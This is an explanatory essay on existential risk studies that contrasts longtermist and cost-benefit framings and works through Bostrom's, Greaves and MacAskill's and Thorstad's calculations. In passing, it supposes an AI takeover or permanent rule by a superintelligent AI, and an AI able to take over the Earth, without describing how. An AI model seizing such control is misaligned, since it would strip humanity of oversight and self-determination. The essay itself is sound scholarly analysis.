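# Longtermism or risk analysis: two ways of framing the study of existential risk

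## What is existential risk studies, and what do the two framings disagree about?

Existential risk studies is the academic study of threats of human extinction and comparable permanent losses. Its usual subjects include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence, asteroid impacts and climate change. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) describe the field's aims as identifying such threats, mapping their possible causes, understanding the ethics of such calamities and finding ways to prevent or lessen them. The field is small and about two decades old, and most of its researchers work at a few institutes within wealthy universities.

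These researchers disagree about what the field should be based on. In the longtermist framing, the value of the far future is the basis for the field's definitions, priorities and case for action. This sets extinction apart from every other disaster, because it would prevent everything that might have come afterwards. In the risk-analysis framing, extinction is the far end of a scale that already includes car crashes, epidemics and industrial accidents, and analysts should study and value it with the same tools. People on both sides think extinction would be terrible and often want the same precautions, but they disagree about why it would be terrible, how terrible it would be, and which other risks the field should cover.

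### The basic terms

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would do that, and so would a worldwide dictatorship that never fell, even if billions of people went on living under it. Extinction risk is narrower, because it is only the probability that no humans survive. An asteroid ten kilometres across, like the one that struck 66 million years ago, might kill everybody, so it adds to both risks, while the dictatorship adds only to existential risk.

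A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, but definitions of "large" vary widely. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites one threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of 10% of the world's population. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley) uses 5 billion deaths. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, meets only the first of these thresholds. A probability of "global catastrophe" therefore means little unless the threshold is known.

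What would be lost in such an event depends on one's ethics. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being, including by adding happy people. If everyone alive agreed to have no children and then lived out a contented life, a total utilitarian would count that as a colossal loss, because of all the happy lives that never began. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway, and it is hard to find such a person here. Beard and Torres (2024), in their history of the field, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, quote the philosopher Jan Narveson, who held that a utilitarian wants people to be happy but is "neutral about making happy people".

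Transhumanism is the view that using technology to move beyond present human biology is valuable, for instance by halting ageing or enlarging the powers of the mind. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose papers founded the field, introduced the related term "technological maturity", which means economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) writes that a mature civilisation could, for example, settle space with self-replicating probes and build artificial minds.

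Strong longtermism is the claim that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important choices. Arguments for it usually rely on expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability and adding the results. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives, for example, has an expected value of a thousand lives. The best-known defence of strong longtermism is *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. They apply the claim to career choice and to how a society or an individual should spend money that could go to any cause. A donor who accepts the claim and is choosing between malaria nets and pandemic research would mainly compare how each gift would affect people living centuries or millions of years from now. Thornley, in *Summary*, separates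 two versions of the claim, one about the value of our actions and the other about what we should do. Cremer and Kemp point out that concern for future generations is a much older and weaker idea.

The risk analysts instead use the terms of cost-benefit analysis, in which government agencies compare a policy's costs and benefits in money. Where the benefit is fewer deaths, agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If people will pay $1,180 each to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk, the value is $1,180 ÷ 0.0001, or $11.8 million, the main figure that the US Department of Transportation used for 2021.

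Disaster researchers split a risk into hazard (what could cause harm), exposure (who or what is in its path) and vulnerability (how easily they are harmed). When a supervolcano erupts, the eruption is the hazard, the farmland under the darkened sky is exposed, and a food system that cannot survive a few failed harvests is vulnerable. Measures taken against one risk can also create another, called response risk. Geoengineering, which is deliberate intervention in the climate to counter global warming, is a standard example because it could go catastrophically wrong.

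### Three waves

People worried about human extinction long before existential risk studies existed. Mary Shelley published *The Last Man* in 1826, and in 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Such warnings mostly dealt with one threat at a time. Beard and Torres date the field to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which put the threats into a single category and named it. They divide what followed into three "waves".

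Bostrom's 2002 paper opens with a grid that fits either framing. It sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable, and existential risks are global and terminal. Up to this point, the paper is ordinary risk analysis with one more category. But Bostrom then argues that ordinary risk management is ineffective against existential risks, because humanity learned to manage its other risks by trial and error and has no such experience with these. Much of the later disagreement is about whether he was right to treat existential risks as a separate kind of problem.

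According to Beard and Torres, this first wave rested on total utilitarianism and transhumanism. Bostrom's four classes of risk reflect this. One is sudden extinction, and the other three describe ways humanity might fail to become posthuman, or become posthuman badly. The two commitments also help explain why enthusiasts for technology came to study catastrophe. The technologies they hoped for, such as advanced biotechnology and superintelligent machines, were the ones that looked most dangerous, so someone had to work out how to develop them safely.

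The second wave came with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and do it. The philosopher Toby Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, and the movement began mostly with global poverty. Some members then reasoned that if most people who will ever live are still to come, the best way to help people is to protect the future. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord made that case to a wide public and put the chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six. Effective altruists had no prior commitment to transhumanism. They ranked causes by importance, neglect and tractability, which led many of them to AI safety and engineered pandemics. They also brought money to the field. By Cremer and Kemp's count, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential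 risks from AI (not all of them existential) and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness by December 2021.

Researchers in the third wave come from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy as well as philosophy, and they share no single ethical theory. They have been less interested in single causes than in how a fragile world might collapse. In 2014 Seth Baum, a risk scholar who founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and Itsuki Handoh, who models the Earth system, combined the study of global catastrophe with research on planetary boundaries, the environmental limits within which humanity can safely operate. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and policy researcher, complained that the field favoured "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to a discipline, over slow and messy ones such as soil erosion. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and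 Matthijs Maas, scholars of disaster law in Copenhagen, argued that even a small shock can bring down a society that is already vulnerable. If they are right, researchers who look only for hazards that could end the world on their own will miss some existential risks.

Beard and Torres warn that the waves are not cohesive groups, that no wave replaced an earlier one, and that many scholars have moved between them without feeling any great change of mind. For example, they place Owen Cotton-Barratt in the second wave for a definition of existential risk that he and Ord based on expected value, and in the third for a scheme of layered defences against extinction. Bostrom also reappears in the third, for a classification of civilisation's vulnerabilities. Beard and Torres place themselves in the third wave, so their account of the other two comes from people who had moved away from those approaches.

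The third wave is also distinct from the risk-analysis framing, which has a separate root in economics. Richard Posner, an American judge known for applying economics to law, published *Catastrophe* in 2004, before effective altruism existed. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) summarises the book as arguing that a simple cost-benefit framework could usefully assess asteroid impacts, particle-accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. The minister Andrew Leigh continued that tradition in a lecture of May 2026 (Australian Treasury, 2026). He conceded that expected values are harder to use when nobody can specify the probabilities, but he wanted to keep cost-benefit analysis as a disciplined way to reckon with the loss. A systems researcher of the third wave might welcome Leigh's attention to extinction but still doubt that his method could handle a cascade of interacting failures.

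### Four things a framing can anchor

A framing can serve as the basis for defining the subject, for caring about it, for ranking risks, or for choosing a method of study. One can easily accept a framing for one of these purposes and reject it for another, but people often talk as if the four were inseparable. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating an objection to one as an objection to all.

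Bostrom defines an existential risk by the potential that humanity would lose, so the term covers permanent stagnation and dystopia as well as extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes that definition but sets most of it aside to review a simpler question: "what could kill everyone, and how likely is it to happen?" He can do this without taking a position on how much the far future is worth.

The reason to care about existential risk is a separate question. Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, agrees that the far future is a good reason to prevent catastrophe. But many people are unmoved by this argument, so he reviews the known threats to see how much action depends on it. Very few threats lie wholly in the far future (his examples are certain astronomical events, such as the death of the stars, and the consequences of sending messages to very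 distant aliens). The rest could strike soon, and some could only strike soon. Many precautions against them also bring other benefits. Baum concludes that most useful actions need no appeal to the far future, although some costly ones do.

People who value the far future above everything else can still disagree about which risks or policies come first. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, starts from strong longtermism but rejects "maxipok", Bostrom's rule that altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. One of its examples is a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0% but permanently reduce the value of the future by 5%. If a future without catastrophe is worth V, the expected value is 0.99V without the government and 0.95V with it. Under maxipok, the government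 is still the better choice. The numbers are invented, and Bostrom himself called maxipok at best a rule of thumb, but the example shows that following maxipok and maximising expected value can lead to different choices.

Broadly, researchers can either trace each threat from cause to catastrophe, using experts' best guesses for the probabilities, or study hazard, exposure and vulnerability together. Longtermism is compatible with the second method. Cremer and Kemp, who worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes when they wrote their critique, propose separating the ethics of extinction from the analysis of how extinction might happen, so that researchers do not build their own values into their estimates of risk.

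Their target is what they call the "techno-utopian approach", the combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. This is a critics' label, and they say it describes an ideal type, much as "capitalism" describes countries that differ a great deal. They acknowledge that not every publication in this tradition supports every element, and few authors accept all three. Effective altruists who entered the field were mostly not transhumanists, and *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that strong longtermism requires neither utilitarianism nor the totalist view that adding happy people makes the world better. An argument against transhumanism may thus work against Bostrom's 2002 categories but not apply to Greaves and MacAskill.

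The work of Carl Shulman and Thornley mixes the two framings most clearly. Thornley has argued for longtermism in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, written with Greaves and MacAskill. Yet he and Shulman argue that longtermists should ask governments only for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They use Ord's definition of existential catastrophe but do their calculations for global catastrophes. They take their probabilities largely from Ord and the value of a life from US agencies. They think that saving people now alive is reason enough for governments to pay for far more prevention than they do. They would keep the longtermist argument out of government policy, because many citizens reject its premise and because it would justify extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk.

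This proposal is longtermist because of its motive. Shulman and Thornley expect a policy based on cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy would, and to have a real chance of adoption. The two policies still differ over measures that do little for anyone alive today, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. For these measures, they think longtermists should try to persuade their fellow citizens, and governments should spend only as much as those citizens prove willing to pay.

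## Why would the far future make extinction worse than any other disaster?

Extinction would kill everyone alive, and it would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come afterwards. Longtermists think the second loss could be so large that the deaths would make up only a tiny part of the harm. Their argument has five main premises:

- The future could contain far more people than the present does.
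- Those people would mostly have good lives, and it is a loss if such lives never begin.
- A life has the same value whenever someone lives it.
- Extinction is permanent, while humanity could recover from most lesser disasters.
- The value of reducing a risk is the size of the possible loss multiplied by the cut in its probability.

A longtermist also has to show that people today can reduce the probability of extinction enough to matter. Bostrom combined these premises in the early 2000s, but the ethical ones are much older.

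### Sidgwick and Parfit

Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), thought it arbitrary for a utilitarian to leave out the happiness of any being that can feel pleasure and pain. He also gave happiness the same weight whenever it occurs. Anyone who accepts both ideas has to count all the happiness that extinction would prevent. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, reports that Sidgwick regarded destroying humanity as "by far the greatest of all conceivable crimes".

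The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit agreed that extinction would be much worse than most people think. He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Each is worse than the one before, but Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the 99% war. He expected most people to think the opposite, and they would be right if only deaths counted. With 8 billion people, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, which is 99 times the additional 80 million that the 100% war would kill.

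His reason was the amount of time ahead. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only about 5,000 years old. If that whole span were a single day, civilisation so far would take up less than half a second. After a war that killed 99% of people, the survivors' descendants could still have the rest of that time.

The comparison depends on that recovery. If the 80 million survivors died out within a few centuries, the two wars would be almost equally bad. Bostrom wrote in his 2002 paper that a society reduced to primitive conditions might never recover, because we may already have used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals. This is one reason longtermists worry about irrecoverable collapse as well as extinction.

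Parfit appealed to more than one moral view in explaining why extinction would be so bad. He thought classical utilitarians would agree with him because of the lost happiness, and people who care more about science, art and justice would agree for their own reasons. He also had reason not to rely on the sum of happiness. Classical utilitarianism implies what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose lives are all excellent. Parfit spent much of the book looking for a theory that avoided this, and wrote that he had failed to find one. Bostrom instead took utilitarianism as given and worked out what a utilitarian should do about extinction.

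### How many people could there be?

In 2002, Bostrom argued mostly from the probability of disaster, which he thought it would be misguided to set below 25%. He added that even a probability of about 1% would deserve serious attention because so much was at stake. Like Parfit, he did not yet estimate the number of future people.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives humanity loses for every second that it delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed it has about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. If 10 billion biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so if each person lives for roughly a century, humanity loses more than 10¹³ lives for every second of delay.

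The number is much larger if minds can run on computers. Bostrom cited an estimate that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and he put the processing power of a human brain at 10¹⁷ operations per second or less. That gives 10²⁵ minds per star, or 10³⁸ in the whole supercluster, and a loss of about 10²⁹ lives per second. He rejected an even higher published figure because it assumed that a civilisation could use all the available energy, which no known technology comes close to doing.

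The digital figure matters morally only if those computers would be conscious and have good lives. Bostrom thought it a modest assumption that future lives would be worthwhile. People commonly think that most lives today are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle galaxies could probably provide at least minimally good conditions.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimated total future lives instead of losses per second. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ lives. If future minds run mainly on computers across the reachable universe, his lower bound is 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. The table below includes both figures. Its other figures come from *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, in which Greaves and MacAskill use scenarios by the researcher Toby Newberry.

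| Where people live | Kind of mind | Possible future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, for a million years | Biological | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, for a billion years (Bostrom) | Biological | 10¹⁶ |
| Earth, for a million years | Digital | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | Biological | 10²⁷ |
| Milky Way | Biological | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way | Digital | 10⁴⁵ |
| Reachable universe (Bostrom) | Digital | 10⁵² |

Nearly all of the range in estimates of future lives comes from space settlement and digital minds. These are guesses about technologies that do not exist, but giving them even a very small probability changes the result. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 0.01% chance of biological humans filling the Milky Way adds 10³² to the expected number of future lives, far more than could ever live on Earth. A 50% chance that humanity dies out tomorrow has a much smaller effect, because it only halves the total.

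### Why safety comes before speed

Bostrom argued that a utilitarian should put avoiding existential catastrophe ahead of speed, even if every second of delay means 10²⁹ fewer lives. A delay postpones the start of a very long period, while an existential catastrophe would prevent all of it.

Suppose that a settled future would last a billion years and that every year of it is equally valuable. Raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point would then justify a delay of 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom says "over 10 million". The delays anyone could realistically cause or prevent last years or decades. On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay is justified if it lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

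Bostrom concluded that existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians. In 2002 he had recommended reducing it through "differential technological development", in which people hold back dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones instead of slowing everything down. In biotechnology, for example, that would mean promoting vaccine research and delaying work on biological weapons.

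Bostrom coined the phrase *astronomical waste* for the loss from delaying expansion into space, but later writers have mostly kept the part of his argument about risk. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the phrase notes that those who cite it in support of longtermism typically mean the loss from never expanding into space, or from doing it badly.

### Bostrom's multiplication

The best-known calculation in this literature is in the 2013 paper. Bostrom supposes that the figure of 10⁵² lives has only a 1% chance of being correct. He then asks what it would be worth to reduce existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point". The steps are:

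1. A 1% chance of 10⁵² lives is 10⁵² × 10⁻² = 10⁵⁰ expected lives.
2. A billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻²⁰.
3. The reduction in risk is therefore worth 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ expected lives.

Bostrom himself gives a different figure, writing that the reduction is "worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10¹¹ × 10⁹, or 10²⁰ lives. A reader asked about this on the Effective Altruism Forum in *help me understand this expected value calculation*, and a reply confirmed that the correct figure is 10³⁰, so Bostrom had understated his result by a factor of ten billion.

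The mistake doesn't weaken his argument, since the correct number supports his conclusion more strongly. Even 10²⁰ is more than ten billion times the number of people now alive. But it is hard to have reliable intuitions about quantities when an error this large doesn't change the conclusion.

Bostrom also gives a version that assumes no space settlement or digital minds. If 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth, cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would save 100 million lives in expectation. This is the better calculation to argue about, because someone who finds digital minds absurd can't dismiss it for that reason.

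### Maxipok

In 2002 Bostrom proposed maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning one without existential catastrophe. He contrasted it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. We can never rule out extinction (a collapse of the vacuum that began in a distant galaxy could reach us at any moment), so the worst case is always that everyone is about to die. Maximin would therefore have people enjoy the time they have left, whereas maxipok would have them work to make catastrophe less likely.

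He also hoped the rule would correct a bias in charity. Existential risks are not hurting anyone yet, so people who reduce them get less of the warm feeling that comes from helping a visible victim.

The step from expected value to maxipok needs an extra assumption. The expected value of the future is *pG* + (1 − *p*)*B*, where *p* is the probability of an okay outcome, *G* is the average value of the okay futures and *B* is the average value of the catastrophic ones. If *G* is larger than *B* and nobody can change either, the only way to increase the expected value is to increase *p*. But if people can also change *G*, they might do more good by making a surviving civilisation better than by making survival more likely.

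Forethought's *Against Maxipok* calls the missing assumption "Dichotomy". This is roughly the claim that futures fall into two sharp clusters, very good and very bad, whatever we do. Without it, a longtermist can have reason to reject a policy that makes survival more likely, such as creating a world government that prevents extinction but makes the future permanently worse.

### What each premise contributes

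Transhumanism affects the argument in three ways. It allows for a larger future population, because digital minds need less room and energy than bodies do. It also allows for better lives, since people might live far longer and have much greater mental powers. And it makes permanent stagnation a catastrophe. One of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk in 2002 was the "crunch", in which human life continues but never develops into posthumanity. His examples include "technological arrest", where the transition proves too difficult. A stable world of healthy, contented people who live much as we do for a billion years would be a crunch, though someone without transhumanist values might call it a triumph.

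Someone could accept the factual claim that digital minds can exist without thinking that humanity ought to create them.

Total utilitarianism gives people not yet born the same weight as people alive now. Bostrom shows how much this matters by calculating how bad extinction would be on a person-affecting view instead. If nobody alive now will live to see the stars settled, extinction is bad on that view because it takes about 40 years of life from each existing person. For the population of six billion he used, the loss is 240 billion years. That is a huge disaster, but he placed it in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease. A person-affecting utilitarian would then consider existential risk very important, but not always the top priority.

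The result changes again if some people now alive might survive to enjoy the settled galaxies. To live that long, they would need new medicine before they died of old age. A person-affecting utilitarian would therefore have to weigh speed against safety, whereas a total utilitarian would always choose safety.

Bostrom thought that the astronomical waste argument worked for utilitarians and for most other views on which value adds up across people and does not fade with time. These include views that value relationships, character or beauty as well as happiness. He also allowed for some discounting of the future, but the discount rate would have to be extremely low or fall over time. At a constant 1% a year, a benefit 12,000 years from now shrinks by a factor of about 10⁵², which cancels even his largest estimate.

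Expected value connects these enormous totals to choices people make today. Nobody could detect a 10⁻²⁰ reduction in extinction risk, and most of us would ignore it. But if 10⁵⁰ future lives are at stake, that reduction saves 10³⁰ lives in expectation, which outweighs every other good anyone could do.

### Greaves and MacAskill's argument

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill try to reach a similar conclusion from weaker premises. They ask what a society could achieve with an extra $100. Their benchmark for the near future is malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They define the far future as everything after some distant date, such as 100 years from now. They argue that the best ways to spend the money do much more good after that date than any spending could do before it.

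A natural objection is that the effects of our actions fade over time. Greaves and MacAskill call this the "washing-out hypothesis" and accept that it is true of many choices. Their reply relies on "persistent states", conditions the world would stay in for a very long time once it entered them. If the world might soon settle into one of two such states, and one is much better, a small change in the odds has effects that do not fade. Extinction is the clearest example, because humanity is very unlikely to evolve again. Permanent rule by a superintelligent AI would be another such state.

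They use 10²⁴ as their main estimate of the expected number of future lives, and repeat the calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The lowest figure gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds. For pandemics, they start from a 1 in 22,000 chance of extinction over the next century and assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut it by a hundredth. Each $100 would therefore reduce the chance of extinction by about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶, which they multiply by the expected number of future lives. The table gives their results as lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100.

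| Use of the money | With 10²⁴ future lives | With 10¹⁸ | With 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing extinction-level pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making superintelligent AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Malaria nets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Under the two larger estimates, every intervention outperforms the nets. Under the smallest, which counts only biological people on Earth, asteroid detection falls far short of the nets, pandemic prevention falls just short, and only AI safety does better. For a reader who accepts only that estimate, the whole case therefore depends on the AI safety result.

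That row has the least evidence behind it, as Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge. They assumed a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, well below the 1–10% they found in expert surveys, and judged that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. They wrote in 2021, when very little money went to this work, and were not sure that strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the long-term future.

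### Which premises they drop

Greaves and MacAskill treat space settlement and digital minds as things that might happen, and their argument does not require the transhumanist view that humanity should become posthuman. Their main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives still depends on those technologies, because ten billion lives per century on Earth for a billion years comes to only 10¹⁷.

Greaves and MacAskill concede that the case for preventing extinction may depend on controversial views about the value of creating happy people, such as total utilitarianism, so they turn to a different example. A takeover by AI, or by a dictator who used AI to stay in power forever, could leave a vast population in existence. Work on AI could make those future lives better without changing how many there were, which would be an improvement on most theories of population ethics. The argument holds even if the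 future will be bad on the whole, because making it less bad would still be good.

This answers the objection to strong longtermism, but it no longer singles out extinction as the worst disaster. Someone who sees no loss in happy lives that never begin could agree that the far future matters most, and would then care mainly about who or what controls it. The people extinction would prevent from existing can make it worse than any other disaster only if their absence counts as a loss.

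They argue that people ought to choose one of the best options when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and no serious moral prohibition stands in the way. They think choosing a charity or a career usually meets these conditions. They also do not assume that the right action is always the one with the best consequences. The argument allows strict prohibitions, such as a ban on torture, and they deny that it would justify atrocities for the sake of the long-term good.

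Even if all this is right, it may not demand much. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish the minimal longtermism that the standard arguments establish from a more expansive view, but they reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

Two of the original premises have hardly changed. One is that a life counts equally whenever someone lives it. Greaves and MacAskill call this near-essential and say that even a modest discount on future welfare would defeat their argument. Almost all moral philosophers agree, but economists are more divided. In a survey of academic experts on discounting, 38% accepted a zero rate.

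The other is expected value, or something close to it. Greaves and MacAskill test it with a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one. They think a society's chance of averting catastrophe is large enough to avoid this problem. They estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so, and people already wear seat belts and cycle helmets against much smaller risks. They are less sure about a single donor, whose $10,000 might change the odds by one in ten billion. They tentatively favor expected value even in that case, but they regard its treatment of tiny probabilities as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

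## Does the far-future arithmetic hold up?

Greaves and MacAskill multiply a small reduction in the chance of extinction by the expected number of future lives. That number depends on the risk of extinction in every later century, because humanity could avoid extinction now and still die out in 2200 or 2900. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, built a series of simple models to see how much these later risks matter. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he accepts total utilitarianism and expected value reasoning for the sake of argument, but still concludes that reducing existential risk may be worth far less than longtermists believe.

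### Constant risk

The simplest model, which Thorstad takes from Ord, treats every existential catastrophe as extinction and needs only two numbers. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and each century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − *r*, the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

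*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If *r* is one in six, Ord's estimate for the coming century, the future is worth 5*v*.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged. If humanity survives this century, it gains *v* plus a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, a total of *v*/*r*. The cut raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so it is worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*. Removing this century's risk entirely (*f* = 1) therefore adds only *v*, raising the value of the future from 5*v* to 6*v*.

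Halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk. A higher risk means there is more to prevent, but it also means that whatever people save will probably not last long, and the two effects cancel out.

With 10 billion lives a century, a constant risk of one in six leaves 50 billion expected future lives, which is 2,000 times fewer than the smallest estimate Greaves and MacAskill used. The lives saved per $100 fall from 100 to about 0.06 for AI safety and from 0.02 to about 0.00001 for pandemic prevention, against 0.025 for malaria nets. AI safety still comes out ahead, but only by a factor of two or so. (Someone as pessimistic as Ord would probably put the risk from AI well above the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill assumed, which would widen the gap again.)

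If this model is right, extinction differs from other disasters only in degree. Parfit's 100% war would still be several times worse than his 99% war if its survivors recovered within a century or so, but it would not be millions of times worse. A risk analyst could easily compare the two wars on one scale.

Thorstad then looks for assumptions that would restore the larger numbers, such as later centuries being worth more than this one. If value grows in a straight line, so that the tenth century is worth 10*v*, his formula gives a gain of 6*v* from removing a one-in-six risk this century. If value grows with the square of time, the gain is 66*v*. If it grows with the cube, as it might for a civilisation that spreads through space in every direction, the gain is 1,086*v*. But Thorstad doubts that such expansion will start soon. A late start would raise the gain much less, because with a one-in-six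 risk each century, humanity would probably not survive until the expansion began.

Even if people today could cut the risk by 90% in this century and every later one, the gain would be only 54*v*, and nobody has proposed a way to do that.

### A time of perils

Thorstad thinks the "time of perils" hypothesis is the most promising way to reconcile the claim that existential risk is high today with the claim that reducing it is enormously valuable. The hypothesis is that risk will fall to a low level and stay there if humanity survives the present period of high risk. The idea goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that technological civilisations pass through a dangerous period and either destroy themselves or learn to limit what they do.

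Suppose the risk is one in six this century and one in 10,000 in each later century. The second figure is Ord's estimate of the risk per century from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, so this roughly assumes that people stop endangering themselves after this century.

1. From the next century onwards, the future is worth *v* × 0.9999/0.0001 = 9,999*v*.
2. Adding this century, survival is worth 10,000*v*.
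3. The chance of surviving this century is five in six, so the future is now worth about 8,333*v*.
4. Removing this century's risk raises that to 10,000*v*, a gain of about 1,667*v*.

The same action gained *v* under constant risk. This century's risk is also the same in both cases, so the factor of 1,667 comes entirely from an assumption about later centuries.

The dangerous period also has to be short. The table uses Thorstad's formula to show the gain from removing a one-in-six risk this century, for dangerous periods of different lengths.

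| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 17*v* | 8.6*v* | 4.0*v* | 1.0*v* |
| 1 in 1,000 | 167*v* | 81*v* | 33*v* | 1.0*v* |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,667*v* | 804*v* | 324*v* | 1.2*v* |

With 50 dangerous centuries, humanity has only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of reaching safety, so making the first century safe hardly helps. Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% chance of death each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend a lot on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever she does and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

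### Will the danger pass?

Pessimists think existential risk is high because new technologies are destructive. Future technologies will probably be even more powerful, so by the same reasoning the risk should rise. Anyone who expects it to fall has to explain what will change.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may yet acquire prudence, patience and unity. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a large fall in risk, and tries to estimate how much unity could help. A country with 5% of the world's people bears only a twentieth of the harm from extinction, so uniting it with all the others would give its government at most twenty times as much reason to act. That is far less than the 1,667-fold fall in risk that the example above requires, but the comparison is suggestive at best, since twenty times the motive could produce more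 or less than a twentyfold fall in risk.

It also leaves out how unity might affect conflict. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) argue that several leading theories of international relations predict a worldwide system of institutions that could settle disputes and reduce competition between great powers. They expect such a system to lower the risk from emerging technologies, biological threats and natural hazards. If rivalry drives states to build dangerous technologies quickly, ending it could matter more than Thorstad's factor of twenty suggests. But the system would have to form within a few centuries and last for a very long time.

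Leopold Aschenbrenner uses an economic growth model to argue that existential risk would rise at first and then fall towards zero, as some economists think pollution does when countries grow rich. In the model, risk is proportional to *C*^ε/*H*^β, where *C* is the output of consumer goods, *H* is the output of safety measures, and ε and β describe how strongly each affects risk. If ε and β are equal, risk falls whenever safety output grows faster than consumption. Aschenbrenner expects safety output to grow faster eventually, because rich people gain little from consuming more and have more to lose by dying.

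Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he has two main doubts. First, consumption drives climate change, but the risks that worry pessimists most, engineered pandemics and AI, come from technology. Safety research can add to technological risk, since the means to deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also deflect one towards it. Second, Aschenbrenner's result assumes that societies spend the optimal amount on safety, but pessimists complain that societies spend far too little.

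Settling other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid, but natural hazards are a tiny part of Ord's one-in-six estimate. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would stop an AI able to take over the Earth. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but would take millennia to build.

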